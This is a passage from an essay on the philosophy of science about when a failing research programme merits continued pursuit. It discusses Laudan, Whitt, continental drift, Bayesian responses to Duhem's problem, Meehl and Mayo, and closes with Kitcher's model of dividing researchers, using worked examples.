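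Moser also objects that Laudan rewards ad hoc repairs. On Laudan's measure, for example, Hall's exponent gets credit for Mercury's orbit even though Hall chose it to fit that orbit, and it loses credit only because it gives the wrong motion for the Moon. The measure penalizes a bad repair only if the repair causes problems elsewhere.

The rate of progress also has weaknesses. Members of a tradition can raise it by choosing easy problems, which are often plentiful in a new field. Fashion raises it too, by attracting more researchers, who together usually solve more problems. Suppose the young tradition in the example has 60 researchers and the old one has five. The young one then solves 2/60 ≈ 0.033 problems per researcher each year, and the old one solves 0.2/5 = 0.04. The old tradition is therefore faster per researcher, and a student who joined the young one for its speed would have taken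 its size as a sign of promise.

Laudan could answer that easy problems should have low weights, but he had not yet supplied the weights. He also held that a scientist who adopts a theory to help her career is not being rational in the sense that matters to science. That rules out fashion as a rational motive, but fashion can still affect the count. Dividing the count by the effort spent is a better remedy, and anyone can estimate that effort from the number of people in a field.

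Laudan's rule is also easy to mistake for a necessary condition for rational pursuit, when it is only a sufficient one. It gives no guidance to a scientist whose new idea has solved nothing yet, or to one whose programme has stalled.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Later philosophers looked for signs of promise that do not depend on a record of success. Laurie Anne Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, points out that scientists constantly appeal to a theory's promise when deciding what to work on, though philosophers had said little about how to assess it. She doubted that a high rate of progress is enough even to justify pursuit. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, summarise her criteria as empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Roughly, a promising theory keeps opening up new empirical work, and its conceptual problems seem solvable.

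Whitt's earlier paper, *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (1988), is more concrete about what to look for. It describes three ways a theory can become better equipped to solve problems. The theory's supporters can sharpen its concepts, borrow concepts from theories in other fields, or bring more kinds of evidence under one explanation. Unlike Laudan, Whitt gives experiments and observations a central part in removing conceptual problems.

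Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer started from a theory of justification by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who held that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. A new theory rarely fits together well, so they ask whether it could come to do so. Their account has four criteria:

- *Explanatory power.* The theory offers explanations of phenomena that matter to the field, even if it leaves gaps.
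- *Inferential density.* Its parts support one another through many connections, or could come to do so as people develop it.
- *Consistency.* It is free of contradictions, both internally and with other well-supported theories, or there is some prospect of removing them.
- *Programmatic character.* Its supporters have methods and ideas for tackling its gaps and conflicts.

The last criterion resembles Lakatos's positive heuristic. It distinguishes a theory with some plan for solving a hard problem from one whose proponents can only hope for a solution.

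None of these criteria includes the time, energy and money needed to test a hypothesis. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had argued in the nineteenth century that these should matter a great deal, because there are far too many hypotheses to test them all. He thought scientists should often test an unlikely idea first if the test takes few resources, since they can soon put the idea aside if it fails.

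Duerr and Fischer turn this into a rule. The expected gain from a project depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely it is to produce them. A project is worth pursuing if this gain is large enough relative to the resources it requires, and project P is more worth pursuing than project Q if P offers the better trade-off. The gain can come from an informative failure as well as from proof that the idea is true.

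They do not expect anyone to calculate this exactly. In their version, experts judge how far an idea is likely to achieve virtues such as explanatory power, simplicity and agreement with observation, and weigh these against its shortcomings. The experts must rank the virtues consistently with their judgements about other cases. Someone who praises a favourite theory for its simplicity, for example, cannot dismiss simplicity when a rival has more of it. This limits special pleading, but two consistent experts can still disagree.

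### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He cited the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, fossils of the same land animals on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now warm. According to *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021), he failed to convince his colleagues between 1915 and 1930, and opinion changed only between 1960 and 1975.

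Wegener's weakest point was his explanation of why the continents moved. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed them towards the equator and that the tides dragged them westwards. In the 1920s the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces were far too weak. John Joly proposed that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer under the continents and let them slide, but he persuaded few geologists. Arthur Holmes then suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below carried the continents along. He admitted that his idea had little scientific value until independent evidence supported it. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year, which later surveys did not confirm.

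Laudan thought it was irrational to accept Wegener's theory in the 1930s, but allowed that working on it could be rational. His view on acceptance is reasonable because the theory conflicted with what physicists knew about the strength of the available forces, which Laudan would count as a serious external conceptual problem.

The rivals had serious problems too. One theory held that the Earth's surface wrinkled into mountains as the planet cooled and shrank, and that land bridges between the continents had sunk into the sea. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, notes that the discovery of radioactive heat undermined the idea of steady cooling. The sinking of land bridges also conflicted with isostasy, the principle that lighter continental rock floats on the denser rock beneath it. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".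 Oreskes doubts that the missing mechanism explains why geologists rejected drift. They had accepted ice ages long before they agreed on a cause.

Laudan's rule of working on the theory with the higher rate of progress probably favoured continental drift in the 1920s. Supporters of drift were adding successes while the shrinking-Earth theory was losing some of its own. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, spent several months in South America in 1923 and found many more matches between its rocks and those of southern Africa. By the 1940s the drift theory was progressing more slowly, and Laudan's rule no longer clearly supported working on it.

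Continental drift does better on the later criteria. Du Toit's work meets Whitt's criterion of empirical fertility, since he used the hypothesis to decide which rocks to compare. Holmes borrowed from the physics of radioactivity, and Wegener had explained coastlines, fossils and ancient climates together. Conceptual viability is more doubtful, because Holmes had shown how the continents might move but not that they did.

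Šešelja and Erik Weber applied the four criteria to the case and concluded that drift was worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century, and that scientists who dismissed it as unworthy of pursuit were being irrational. The programmatic criterion matters most here. Repeated failure to find a mechanism would have been much worse if nobody had known how to look for a better one. But geologists could look by studying the heat and structure of the Earth's interior, and some did. After expeditions in the early 1930s, the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz concluded there must be currents in the rock below the crust.

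The failure of the proposed mechanisms also didn't undermine most of Wegener's evidence. Jeffreys's calculation ruled out two causes of movement, but the fossils and the traces of ice still needed an explanation. People searching for Vulcan were in a weaker position, because they had little besides Mercury's orbit to suggest that it existed, and each failed search ruled out another place it might be.

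On Peirce's approach, whether drift was worth working on also depends on the kind of work. Comparing rocks on two continents was fairly cheap, and poor matches could have counted against drift. Surveying the ocean floor was expensive, and the instruments were not yet good enough. A geologist in 1930 therefore had good reason to make more comparisons like du Toit's, but a weaker case for a fleet of survey ships.

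Some contemporaries objected to Wegener's manner. Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (quoted in *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, Indian National Centre for Ocean Information Services). If Lake was right, readers had reason not to take Wegener's word for his conclusions. But that was a poor reason to avoid the subject, because other people could check the rocks themselves.

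Hindsight makes the case for pursuit look stronger than it was. In the 1950s, physicists found that the magnetism of old rocks in Europe and North America could be reconciled if the Atlantic had once been closed. In the 1960s, surveys of magnetic stripes on the ocean floor showed that new crust forms at ridges and spreads outwards. Many of the people who produced this evidence had not spent years developing Wegener's programme. Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the theory that won acceptance also differed from his. Wegener's continents moved through the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics the continents and the ocean floor move together as parts of large plates.

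Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, is suspicious of the tidy story in which decisive evidence finally overcame prejudice. That suspicion is also useful when judging whether a theory was worth pursuing. A geologist in 1930 was right to work on drift because the rivals were in trouble, the hypothesis suggested research within her means, and there were ways to investigate its missing mechanism. The later success of plate tectonics does not show that she was right. These reasons would have held even if the ocean floor had turned out to have no magnetic stripes.

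## Bayesian accounts of how much each failure counts

A geologist in 1930 could list the successes and failures of Wegener's theory, but neither Lakatos nor Laudan explained how far one more failure should lower her confidence in it. Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, treat a scientist's confidence in a hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1 and use probability theory to calculate how each new result should change it. The Bayesians Colin Howson and the same Peter Urbach who rated the intelligence programmes in 1974 claimed that "the questions left unanswered by Lakatos are answered with the help of Bayes's theorem". The American philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes and disputes this claim in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996).

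The odds on a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who learns of a new result should multiply her odds on the theory by the result's probability if the theory is true, divided by the result's probability if the theory is false.

If T is the theory, E is the result and the vertical bar means "given", the rule is

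P(T | E) / P(¬T | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | ¬T)] × [P(T) / P(¬T)].

Bayesians call a theory's probability before a result is known its prior. A surprising result does not make a theory less probable if the result would have been just as surprising were the theory false.

### Prout's hypothesis and chlorine

Jon Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) developed a method he had first published in 1979 for dividing the blame when a failed prediction refutes a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses only as a group. Howson and Urbach's *Scientific Reasoning* (2005) made the method popular and applied it to Prout's hypothesis that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's.

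Chemists in 1815 had good reason to doubt their measurements. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* lists gas densities that Prout took from other scientists. On those figures, nitrogen is 13.3 times as dense as hydrogen, oxygen 15.1 times and chlorine 34.0 times. Prout distrusted the figure for hydrogen, because such a light gas is hard to weigh, and calculated a lower one from the density of ammonia. With his figure, the multiples become about 14.0, 15.9 and 35.8, which are close to whole numbers for nitrogen and oxygen but not for chlorine.

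Let T be Prout's hypothesis and let A be the auxiliary hypothesis that the chlorine was pure and the measurement accurate. Suppose a chemist gives T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and thinks the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the other. She then estimates how likely a value such as 35.83 was:

- If T and A are both true, the probability is 0, because an accurate measurement of pure chlorine would have given a whole number.
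- If T is true and A is false, it is 0.02. An error could have produced many values, but values near a whole number are more likely than others.
- If T is false, it is 0.01 whether or not A is true. Atomic weights could then have any decimals, and there are a hundred possible pairs.

Multiplying the priors by these chances gives:

| Prout's hypothesis (T) | Pure and accurate (A) | Prior | Chance of the result | Product |
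|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. The new probability of T is 0.0072/0.0082, or about 0.88, and that of A is 0.0006/0.0082, or about 0.07. The chemist should do much as Prout's supporters did, keeping almost all her confidence in Prout's hypothesis and concluding that something was wrong with the chlorine or the measurement.

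A failure counts more against a hypothesis as chemists become surer of their methods. If the chemist had given A a probability of 0.9, the probability of Prout's hypothesis would have fallen to 0.64; at 0.99, to 0.15. Jean Stas was in something like this last position by 1860. According to Scientific American's *Atomic Weights*, he undertook his measurements to test Prout's hypothesis, and the gaps he found were several times larger than the scatter among his repeated measurements. So Prout's early supporters and Stas could both have been reasonable in reaching opposite conclusions.

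T and A were both false, though the chemist in the example gives that combination a probability of only about 0.05. Only Prout's broader idea, that all atoms share a few common units, survived. Dorling thought that whether a scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 often depends on how much we take the theory to cover. The chemist's probability of 0.88 is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which version of Prout's idea it applies to.

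### Why rivals matter

Dorling's own example begins with records of old eclipses, which suggested that the Moon was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to derive this from Newton's theory, which astronomers celebrated as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mathematical mistake in the derivation, and correcting it left part of the effect unexplained. The observations that had supported Newton's theory now conflicted with it, yet astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences did not slow the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the Earth turns more slowly, days get longer, so the Moon travels further in each one and seems to speed up.

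Dorling argued that this reaction was rational. His formula for the theory is

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + r × odds on A).

Here r is the share of belief in Newton's rivals that goes to rivals able to explain the result without giving up A. Dorling put r at 1/50, since nearly all the serious rivals had as much trouble with the Moon as Newton did. He then tried several priors:

| Prior for T | Prior for A | T afterwards | A afterwards |
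|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

Even if an astronomer starts with a confidence of 0.6 in Newton's theory and 0.9 in the auxiliary hypothesis, the failure counts almost entirely against the auxiliary hypothesis. The rivals to Newton's theory do not explain the Moon's motion either, so giving up the theory would not help him. If every rival had predicted the result, r would be 1 and his confidence in Newton's theory would fall from 0.6 to 0.13.

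So a failure counts against a core mainly when some plausible rival would have led people to expect it. This gives a reason for Lakatos's remark that there is no refutation without a better theory. Dorling also used the same point to explain why Marx's failed prediction about wages counted so heavily against his theory. Almost anyone who rejected the theory would have expected workers' living standards to rise.

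A failed prediction can raise confidence in a theory. Dorling's example is Einstein and Wander de Haas's experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating currents in matter. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists could find no cause for the discrepancy, yet without the currents they would hardly have expected any such effect. They took the experiment as strong support for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

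Le Verrier could have applied Dorling's reasoning to Mercury in 1859, and it would have misled him. Suppose he had assigned a probability of 0.9 to Newton's law and 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that there was no unseen matter near the Sun. With r at 1/50, his probability for Newton's law would have fallen only to 0.897, and he would have become almost certain that Vulcan, or something like it, existed.

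Repeated failed searches would eventually have lowered Le Verrier's confidence in Newton's law. Suppose that each search had a 90 per cent chance of finding the matter if it was there, and that the searches were independent. The probability of Newton's law would have been 0.87 after one failed search, 0.69 after two and below 0.25 after three. The early failures would have had little effect because Le Verrier started out so sure that the matter existed. Once he had nearly ruled it out, the only explanation left would have been that the law was wrong. The real searches were much less thorough, so astronomers had reason to lose confidence more slowly.

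### Five failures, then ten

The following calculation is the author's own and uses invented numbers. Suppose the members of a programme try one extension after another, and start by giving the core a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the core is true, each extension has a 0.3 chance of success. If it is false, each has a 0.05 chance, because an extension can still succeed by luck or for some unrelated reason. For now, assume that one extension's failure has no effect on the others' chances once we know whether the core is true.

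An extension fails with probability 0.7 if the core is true and 0.95 if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. After n failures in a row,

odds on the core = 4 × (0.7/0.95)ⁿ.

Unlike this ambitious core, a modest one might give each extension only a 0.1 chance of success. Each failure then multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

| Failures in a row | Ambitious core (0.3) | Modest core (0.1) |
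|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

A core that gives its extensions little chance of success loses little support when they fail. One failed extension counts against the ambitious core as much as five or six count against the modest one. But a successful extension also helps the modest core less, multiplying its odds by only 2, compared with 0.3/0.05 = 6 for the ambitious core.

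Members of a programme can exploit this by lowering the chance of success they claim to have expected after the failures arrive. Someone who promised 0.3 at the start but says after ten failures that he only ever expected 0.1 raises his probability for the core from 0.16 to 0.70 without learning anything. It helps if members write down the chance of success they expect, along with the core, before they begin.

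The calculation also gives the rate at which new predictions have to succeed, which Lakatos left vague. For the ambitious core, one success offsets nearly six failures, so belief in it holds steady if about one extension in seven succeeds. For the modest core, the required rate is about one in fourteen.

### When failures share a cause

The ten failures count for much less if the extensions all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose the researchers test every extension with one instrument, which has an even chance of being useless. If it is useless, every extension fails. If it works, each extension has a 0.6 chance of success with a true core and 0.1 with a false one. Each extension on its own still has the same 0.3 and 0.05 chances as before.

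After ten failures, belief in the core is now about 0.75 instead of 0.16, while belief in the instrument has fallen from 0.5 to 0.07. Belief in the core falls to a low of 0.71 after three failures and then rises. By then the researchers have started to suspect the instrument, and the more they suspect it, the less the earlier failures count against the core.

Prout's supporters were in a similar position, since their chemical methods could not separate chlorine's two kinds of atom. After the first few attempts, further purification provided very little evidence about whether Prout was right.

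To avoid wasting failures in this way, researchers can vary the instruments, materials and assumptions from one extension to the next, and separately test any assumption they can't vary. They should also name a suspected shared cause before using it as an excuse, because almost any series of failures has something in common. If they blame an instrument but keep failing after replacing it with ones that others have checked, that excuse no longer protects the programme's core.

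### Whether to try again

Belief in a core doesn't settle whether to pursue it, since a researcher may work on an idea she thinks is probably false. After ten independent failures, the ambitious core has a probability of 0.16. The chance that the next extension succeeds is

0.16 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09.

Nearly half of the roughly 0.09 chance of success comes from the possibility that the extension works even though the core is false. If an attempt takes a year's work, it is worth making when success would be worth more than about eleven years' work and nobody has a better use for the time. The value of a success includes what researchers would learn from it, since it would raise their belief in the core from 0.16 to 0.53 and double the following attempt's chance of success to 0.18.

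After ten failures, the modest core still has a 0.70 probability of being true, but its next extension has only about a 0.085 chance of working. A researcher who wants a working result therefore has slightly more reason to try extending the ambitious core, even though she thinks that core is probably false and the modest one is probably true. A programme's defenders therefore need to show more than that its central idea is probably right to justify funding the next attempt.

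Whether to continue with a programme depends as much on the alternatives as on its chance of success. Suppose another programme offers the same benefit for the same effort, with a steady 0.15 chance of success per attempt. The ambitious core's chance starts at 0.25 and is still higher after five failures, at 0.17. After six it is just below 0.15, and the researcher should switch. This partly answers Feyerabend, who thought that any time limit had to be arbitrary, because the limit here follows from estimates, although people can dispute them.

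Without an alternative, the calculation may never give her a reason to stop. The chance of success can't fall below 0.05, so if success is worth more than twenty attempts, every new attempt looks worthwhile. She should check the 0.05 before relying on it, because it is easy to assume that any attempt has at least a small chance of working, and a long run of failures is evidence that this chance is smaller than she thought.

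### Money in the bank

The calculations so far assume a starting probability. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, explained in 1990 how a theory can earn a high one. His account rates a theory by its track record. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes it as combining Popper's demand for risky tests with Lakatos's idea of progress. Meehl used the term "Lakatosian defense" for keeping a theory after a failed prediction and changing something around it.

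Meehl proposed that scientists should defend a theory only if it has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions. A prediction earns credit if its success would be a "damn strange coincidence" were the theory completely wrong. Meehl took that phrase from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of Meehl's paper, adds that in his view scientists should repair a theory by changing the parts outside its core, and that the change should follow from the core and lead to something new.

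Meehl also suggested a rough way to score a prediction. Let S be the range of results that seemed possible without the theory, I the range that the theory allows, and D the distance by which the actual result falls outside that range. Then

score = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S).

The first bracket measures how risky the prediction was, and the second how close it came. Clairaut's forecast for Halley's comet, for example, allowed a range of two months. If we take S to be two years, the riskiness is 1 − 2/24, or about 0.92. The comet arrived a couple of days outside his range, so the score is about 0.91. Popper's rule, applied strictly, would count this near miss as a failure, but Meehl gives it almost full credit. Someone who had predicted only that the comet would come sometime in those two years would have scored zero.

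Meehl's principles fit Bayes' rule well, since a result that would be a strange coincidence without the theory has a low P(E | ¬T) and so greatly raises the theory's odds. If the ambitious core had started at a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, ten failures would have lowered it to about 0.05. If two extensions had succeeded before those failures, it would still be at 0.63.

There was also good reason to think Prout's hypothesis contained some truth, even though chlorine did not fit it. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that randomly scattered atomic weights would lie as close to whole numbers as the actual ones do only about once in a thousand times.

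Meehl mainly criticised his own field, psychology. He thought nearly all psychological traits are correlated to some degree. A psychologist who predicts only that two traits will rise together has about an even chance of being right without any theory, so success at most doubles the odds that his theory is true. In another article from the same year, Meehl (1990) asked whether psychologists should repair a theory with a mixed record or "give it up as a bad job". He found that his colleagues, like him, were often confused after reading a review of the research.

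A young programme has had no time to build a record, so by Meehl's principles its members have little justification for explaining away failures. They can still work on it, as Laudan allowed, but they should not treat its core as having earned protection. A good record doesn't guarantee that a defence will succeed. Newton's theory had a better record than any other when Le Verrier defended it by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

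### Are the numbers chosen to fit?

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, compares Dorling's method to a homework problem. The historian already knows that astronomers blamed the tides and kept Newton's theory, and he looks for probabilities that lead to this answer. With enough freedom, he will find some. He could reach the opposite verdict just as easily by swapping the probabilities he assigned to the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis. The Bayesian philosopher Stephan Hartmann (2024) also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, though he thinks Bayesian methods are making good progress elsewhere in the philosophy of science.

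Dorling replied by varying the numbers, which works well for the priors. Mayo objects that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves too little probability for theories nobody has thought of. But if an astronomer had given Newton's theory only 0.5 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.49, and the failure would still have counted almost entirely against the auxiliary hypothesis.

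The reply is weaker for r, the share of rivals that could explain the result. An astronomer who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.9 ends with 0.56 for Newton's theory if r is 1/50, but only 0.21 if r is 1/2. Dorling based his estimate of r on the known rivals and added an allowance for unknown ones. Nobody in 1859 could have made that allowance accurately for Mercury, because the theory that explained its orbit did not exist yet. A Bayesian calculation is therefore most useful for showing which estimate two people disagree about. If they disagree about r, they should look for rivals instead of arguing about how much they trust Newton's theory.

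### Strevens, Fitelson and Waterman

Michael Strevens raised a different problem in 2001. A result such as 35.83 affects belief in Prout's hypothesis in two ways. It shows that T and A can't both be true, and it may also favour T or its rivals for some other reason. Strevens thought that only the effect of ruling out the combination belongs to Duhem's problem, so he calculated that part separately:

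new P(T) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)].

Strevens's formula lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary hypothesis from 0.6 to 0.13, instead of to 0.88 and 0.07. When the two hypotheses are independent, the one that scientists trusted more always keeps a larger fraction of its probability. Scientists also don't have to estimate how likely the result was under each rival, and those estimates are the hardest numbers to defend.

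Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification assumes far more than it seems to. The formula gives the full change in belief only if the result bears on T solely by showing that T and A are not both true. This holds, for example, if the result was equally likely under every remaining combination of truth values for T and A. The Moon result was not equally likely under each, because most rivals to Newton's theory did not predict the effect either. For an astronomer who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.9, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.13, while Dorling's lowers it only to 0.56.

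Strevens replied that he meant to isolate one part of the change and had not claimed that it was always the whole. That is a fair defence of the formula, but anyone deciding what to believe about Newton needs to know the whole change. Dorling's method is better for that purpose, even though it requires more estimates. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two, also favours Dorling's method.

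### Mayo's demand for evidence

Mayo's deeper objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. An astronomer who strongly believes in Newton's theory and knows of no good rival will conclude that tidal friction is slowing the Earth, without having examined the tides. Mayo thinks the astronomer has described his beliefs but has not yet shown where the error lies, and that he needs positive evidence about the tides to do so, whatever he thinks of Newton's theory.

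Mayo bases her alternative on what she calls severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and if the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. She accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor, but points out that a doctor can test for a throat infection without first listing every other illness that causes a sore throat. Scientists can often test an auxiliary hypothesis separately in the same way. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) similarly argue in *Duhem's problem revisited* that scientists usually know more about their assumptions than logic alone can establish, and that this can justify suspecting one in particular.

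One of Mayo's examples shows why she cares about the procedure as well as the result. A researcher expects a treatment to raise the risk of lung cancer, but the treated group has no more cancer than the others. He searches the data until he finds that the treated group took more vitamins, and says that the vitamins hid the effect. Or he looks through other health risks until he finds one that is higher in the treated group. If he checks twenty unrelated risks, each with a one per cent chance of a false alarm, he has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

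The same thing can happen when a programme tries many extensions. Suppose one of the ambitious core's ten extensions succeeds. Someone who hears only about the success will raise her belief in the core from 0.80 to 0.96, but someone who hears about all ten attempts will lower it to 0.61. A Bayesian can account for the failures only if she knows about them, whereas Mayo's approach requires researchers to ask how many attempts there were.

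Astronomers eventually got the evidence Mayo asks for in the case of the Moon. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, the Sun and the planets should also seem to speed up, each in proportion to its own motion. Harold Spencer Jones showed in 1939 that they do. In Mayo's terms, the tidal explanation could have failed this test if it were wrong. But for decades before that, astronomers had to decide how far to trust Newton, and Dorling's method offers some guidance for that period. It would be a mistake to use the method instead of such a test when one is available.

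The two accounts come closest to agreeing about the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. At Sobral in Brazil, a small telescope gave roughly the value Einstein predicted and a larger one gave roughly Newton's. The astronomers rejected the larger telescope's result. Dorling thinks they were right, because heat could easily have distorted its mirror in a way that turned Einstein's value into Newton's, while nobody could think of a fault that would do the reverse to the small telescope. The astronomers had also recorded that the larger telescope's focus changed during the eclipse and blurred the stars, although Dorling says there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time. They therefore had some independent evidence of a fault, as Mayo requires, and did not have to rely only on what they already believed about Einstein.

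## How many researchers should stay with a failing programme

Musgrave told scientific communities to put most of their effort into progressive programmes, but he did not say how large a share that should be. Other philosophers have since used mathematical models and computer simulations to try to work out how a community should divide its researchers to have the best chance of solving a problem. The best division can include people working on a programme that everyone, including them, considers less promising.

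### Kitcher's model

Philip Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that when the evidence for two theories is nearly equal, a scientific community should have people working on both. He imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would work on phlogiston until noon and switch as soon as they heard the news. Each would be behaving sensibly, but Kitcher calls such a community badly run. He thinks Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but that his persistence was no bad thing for chemistry.

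Kitcher argues that Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and working on it does not solve this problem. He thinks a scientist who only wants true beliefs of her own should work on the theory she believes, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. This is slightly too strong, because the next extension of a less probable theory can be more likely to succeed. But Kitcher is right that she has more reason to work on the less probable theory once she can count on colleagues to work on the more probable one.

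His model has N chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs (method 1) or build models by guesswork (method 2), and everyone agrees that the X-rays are more promising. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

The number p is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers bring it close to that ceiling. Each new worker adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. At the best split, moving a chemist from one method to the other gains nothing, which means that one more worker would add the same amount to either:

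p₁ × e^(−kn) = p₂ × e^(−k(N − n)).

Taking logarithms gives the number who should use method 1:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some chemists should use the worse method whenever this is less than N. That happens if the community is large, if the methods respond quickly to extra workers, or if the two ceilings are close.

The formula also implies that the better method should have (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k more workers than its rival, whatever the size of the community. If its ceiling is twice as high as its rival's and each worker halves a method's remaining distance from its ceiling, it should have exactly one more worker, whether there are 7 chemists or 101. This looks strange for a large community, but the exact split hardly matters there because both methods are so near their ceilings.

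Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each of two methods needs the whole community to achieve all it can, everyone should join the more promising one. A programme that depends on one very large machine may be like this, since splitting the community between two machines could leave both unfinished and unusable.

### Six researchers and two programmes

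An example with invented numbers shows how much dividing researchers between two programmes can improve the chance of success. Six researchers choose between programme A, which has the better prospects, and programme B, which has been failing. With n researchers, A succeeds with a chance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with a chance of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). Unlike Kitcher's methods, the programmes succeed or fail independently, so both may succeed. If their chances are a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

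| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The best split is four researchers on A and two on B. A sixth researcher on A raises the community's chance of success by only about 0.01, because the other five already give A most of the chance of success it can have. If she moves to B instead, she raises the community's chance by 0.045, because B may succeed if A fails.

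Researchers who each choose the programme more likely to succeed will not arrive at this split. Even a researcher who knows that the other five are on A will join A, because its chance of success is 0.79, while B's would be 0.20 with her as its only member.

The example can also show how many people should stay as B gets worse. If B's failures lower everyone's estimate of its ceiling while A's stays at 0.8, the best number changes as follows:

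| B's ceiling | Best number on B |
|---|---|
| 0.67 to 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.11 to 0.33 | 1 |
| Below 0.11 | 0 |

So B could lose more than two-thirds of its original promise and still merit one of the six researchers. The gain over putting everyone on A is small, however. It is less than four percentage points for the best split in the first table, and only one point when B's ceiling is 0.2.

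Kitcher's own condition for rival theories is harder to meet. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, and that their probabilities are q₁ and q₂. He gives a value of u to the outcome in which everyone has worked on the true theory, −u to the outcome in which everyone has worked on the false one, and a smaller positive value v to the outcome in which a divided community settles the question. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its anomalies once enough people work on it, the community should divide when

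p × v > (q₁ − q₂) × u.

At 0.51 against 0.49, p × v need only exceed 2 per cent of u. At 0.9 against 0.1 it must exceed 80 per cent, so p and v/u must both be very high. The condition covers only divisions that give both theories a fair trial, so one or two holdouts may still be worth having when it is not met. But the condition gives little support for keeping a large group on a theory that almost everyone has good reason to think false.

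### Credit for being first

If sensible researchers all choose A, a few of them need another reason to work on B. Kitcher suggests ambition. He imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. A worker's chance of the prize is then p(n)/n, so a crowded method is less attractive.

In the example, each of six researchers on A has a 0.79/6 ≈ 0.13 chance of the prize, while a researcher alone on B would have 0.20, so one of them moves. The five left on A then have 0.155 each, and a second person on B would have only 0.15, so no one else moves. Selfish researchers therefore end up with five on A and one on B, which gives the community a 0.82 chance of success. This is almost as good as the best split and better than the 0.79 they would reach if each chose the likelier programme.

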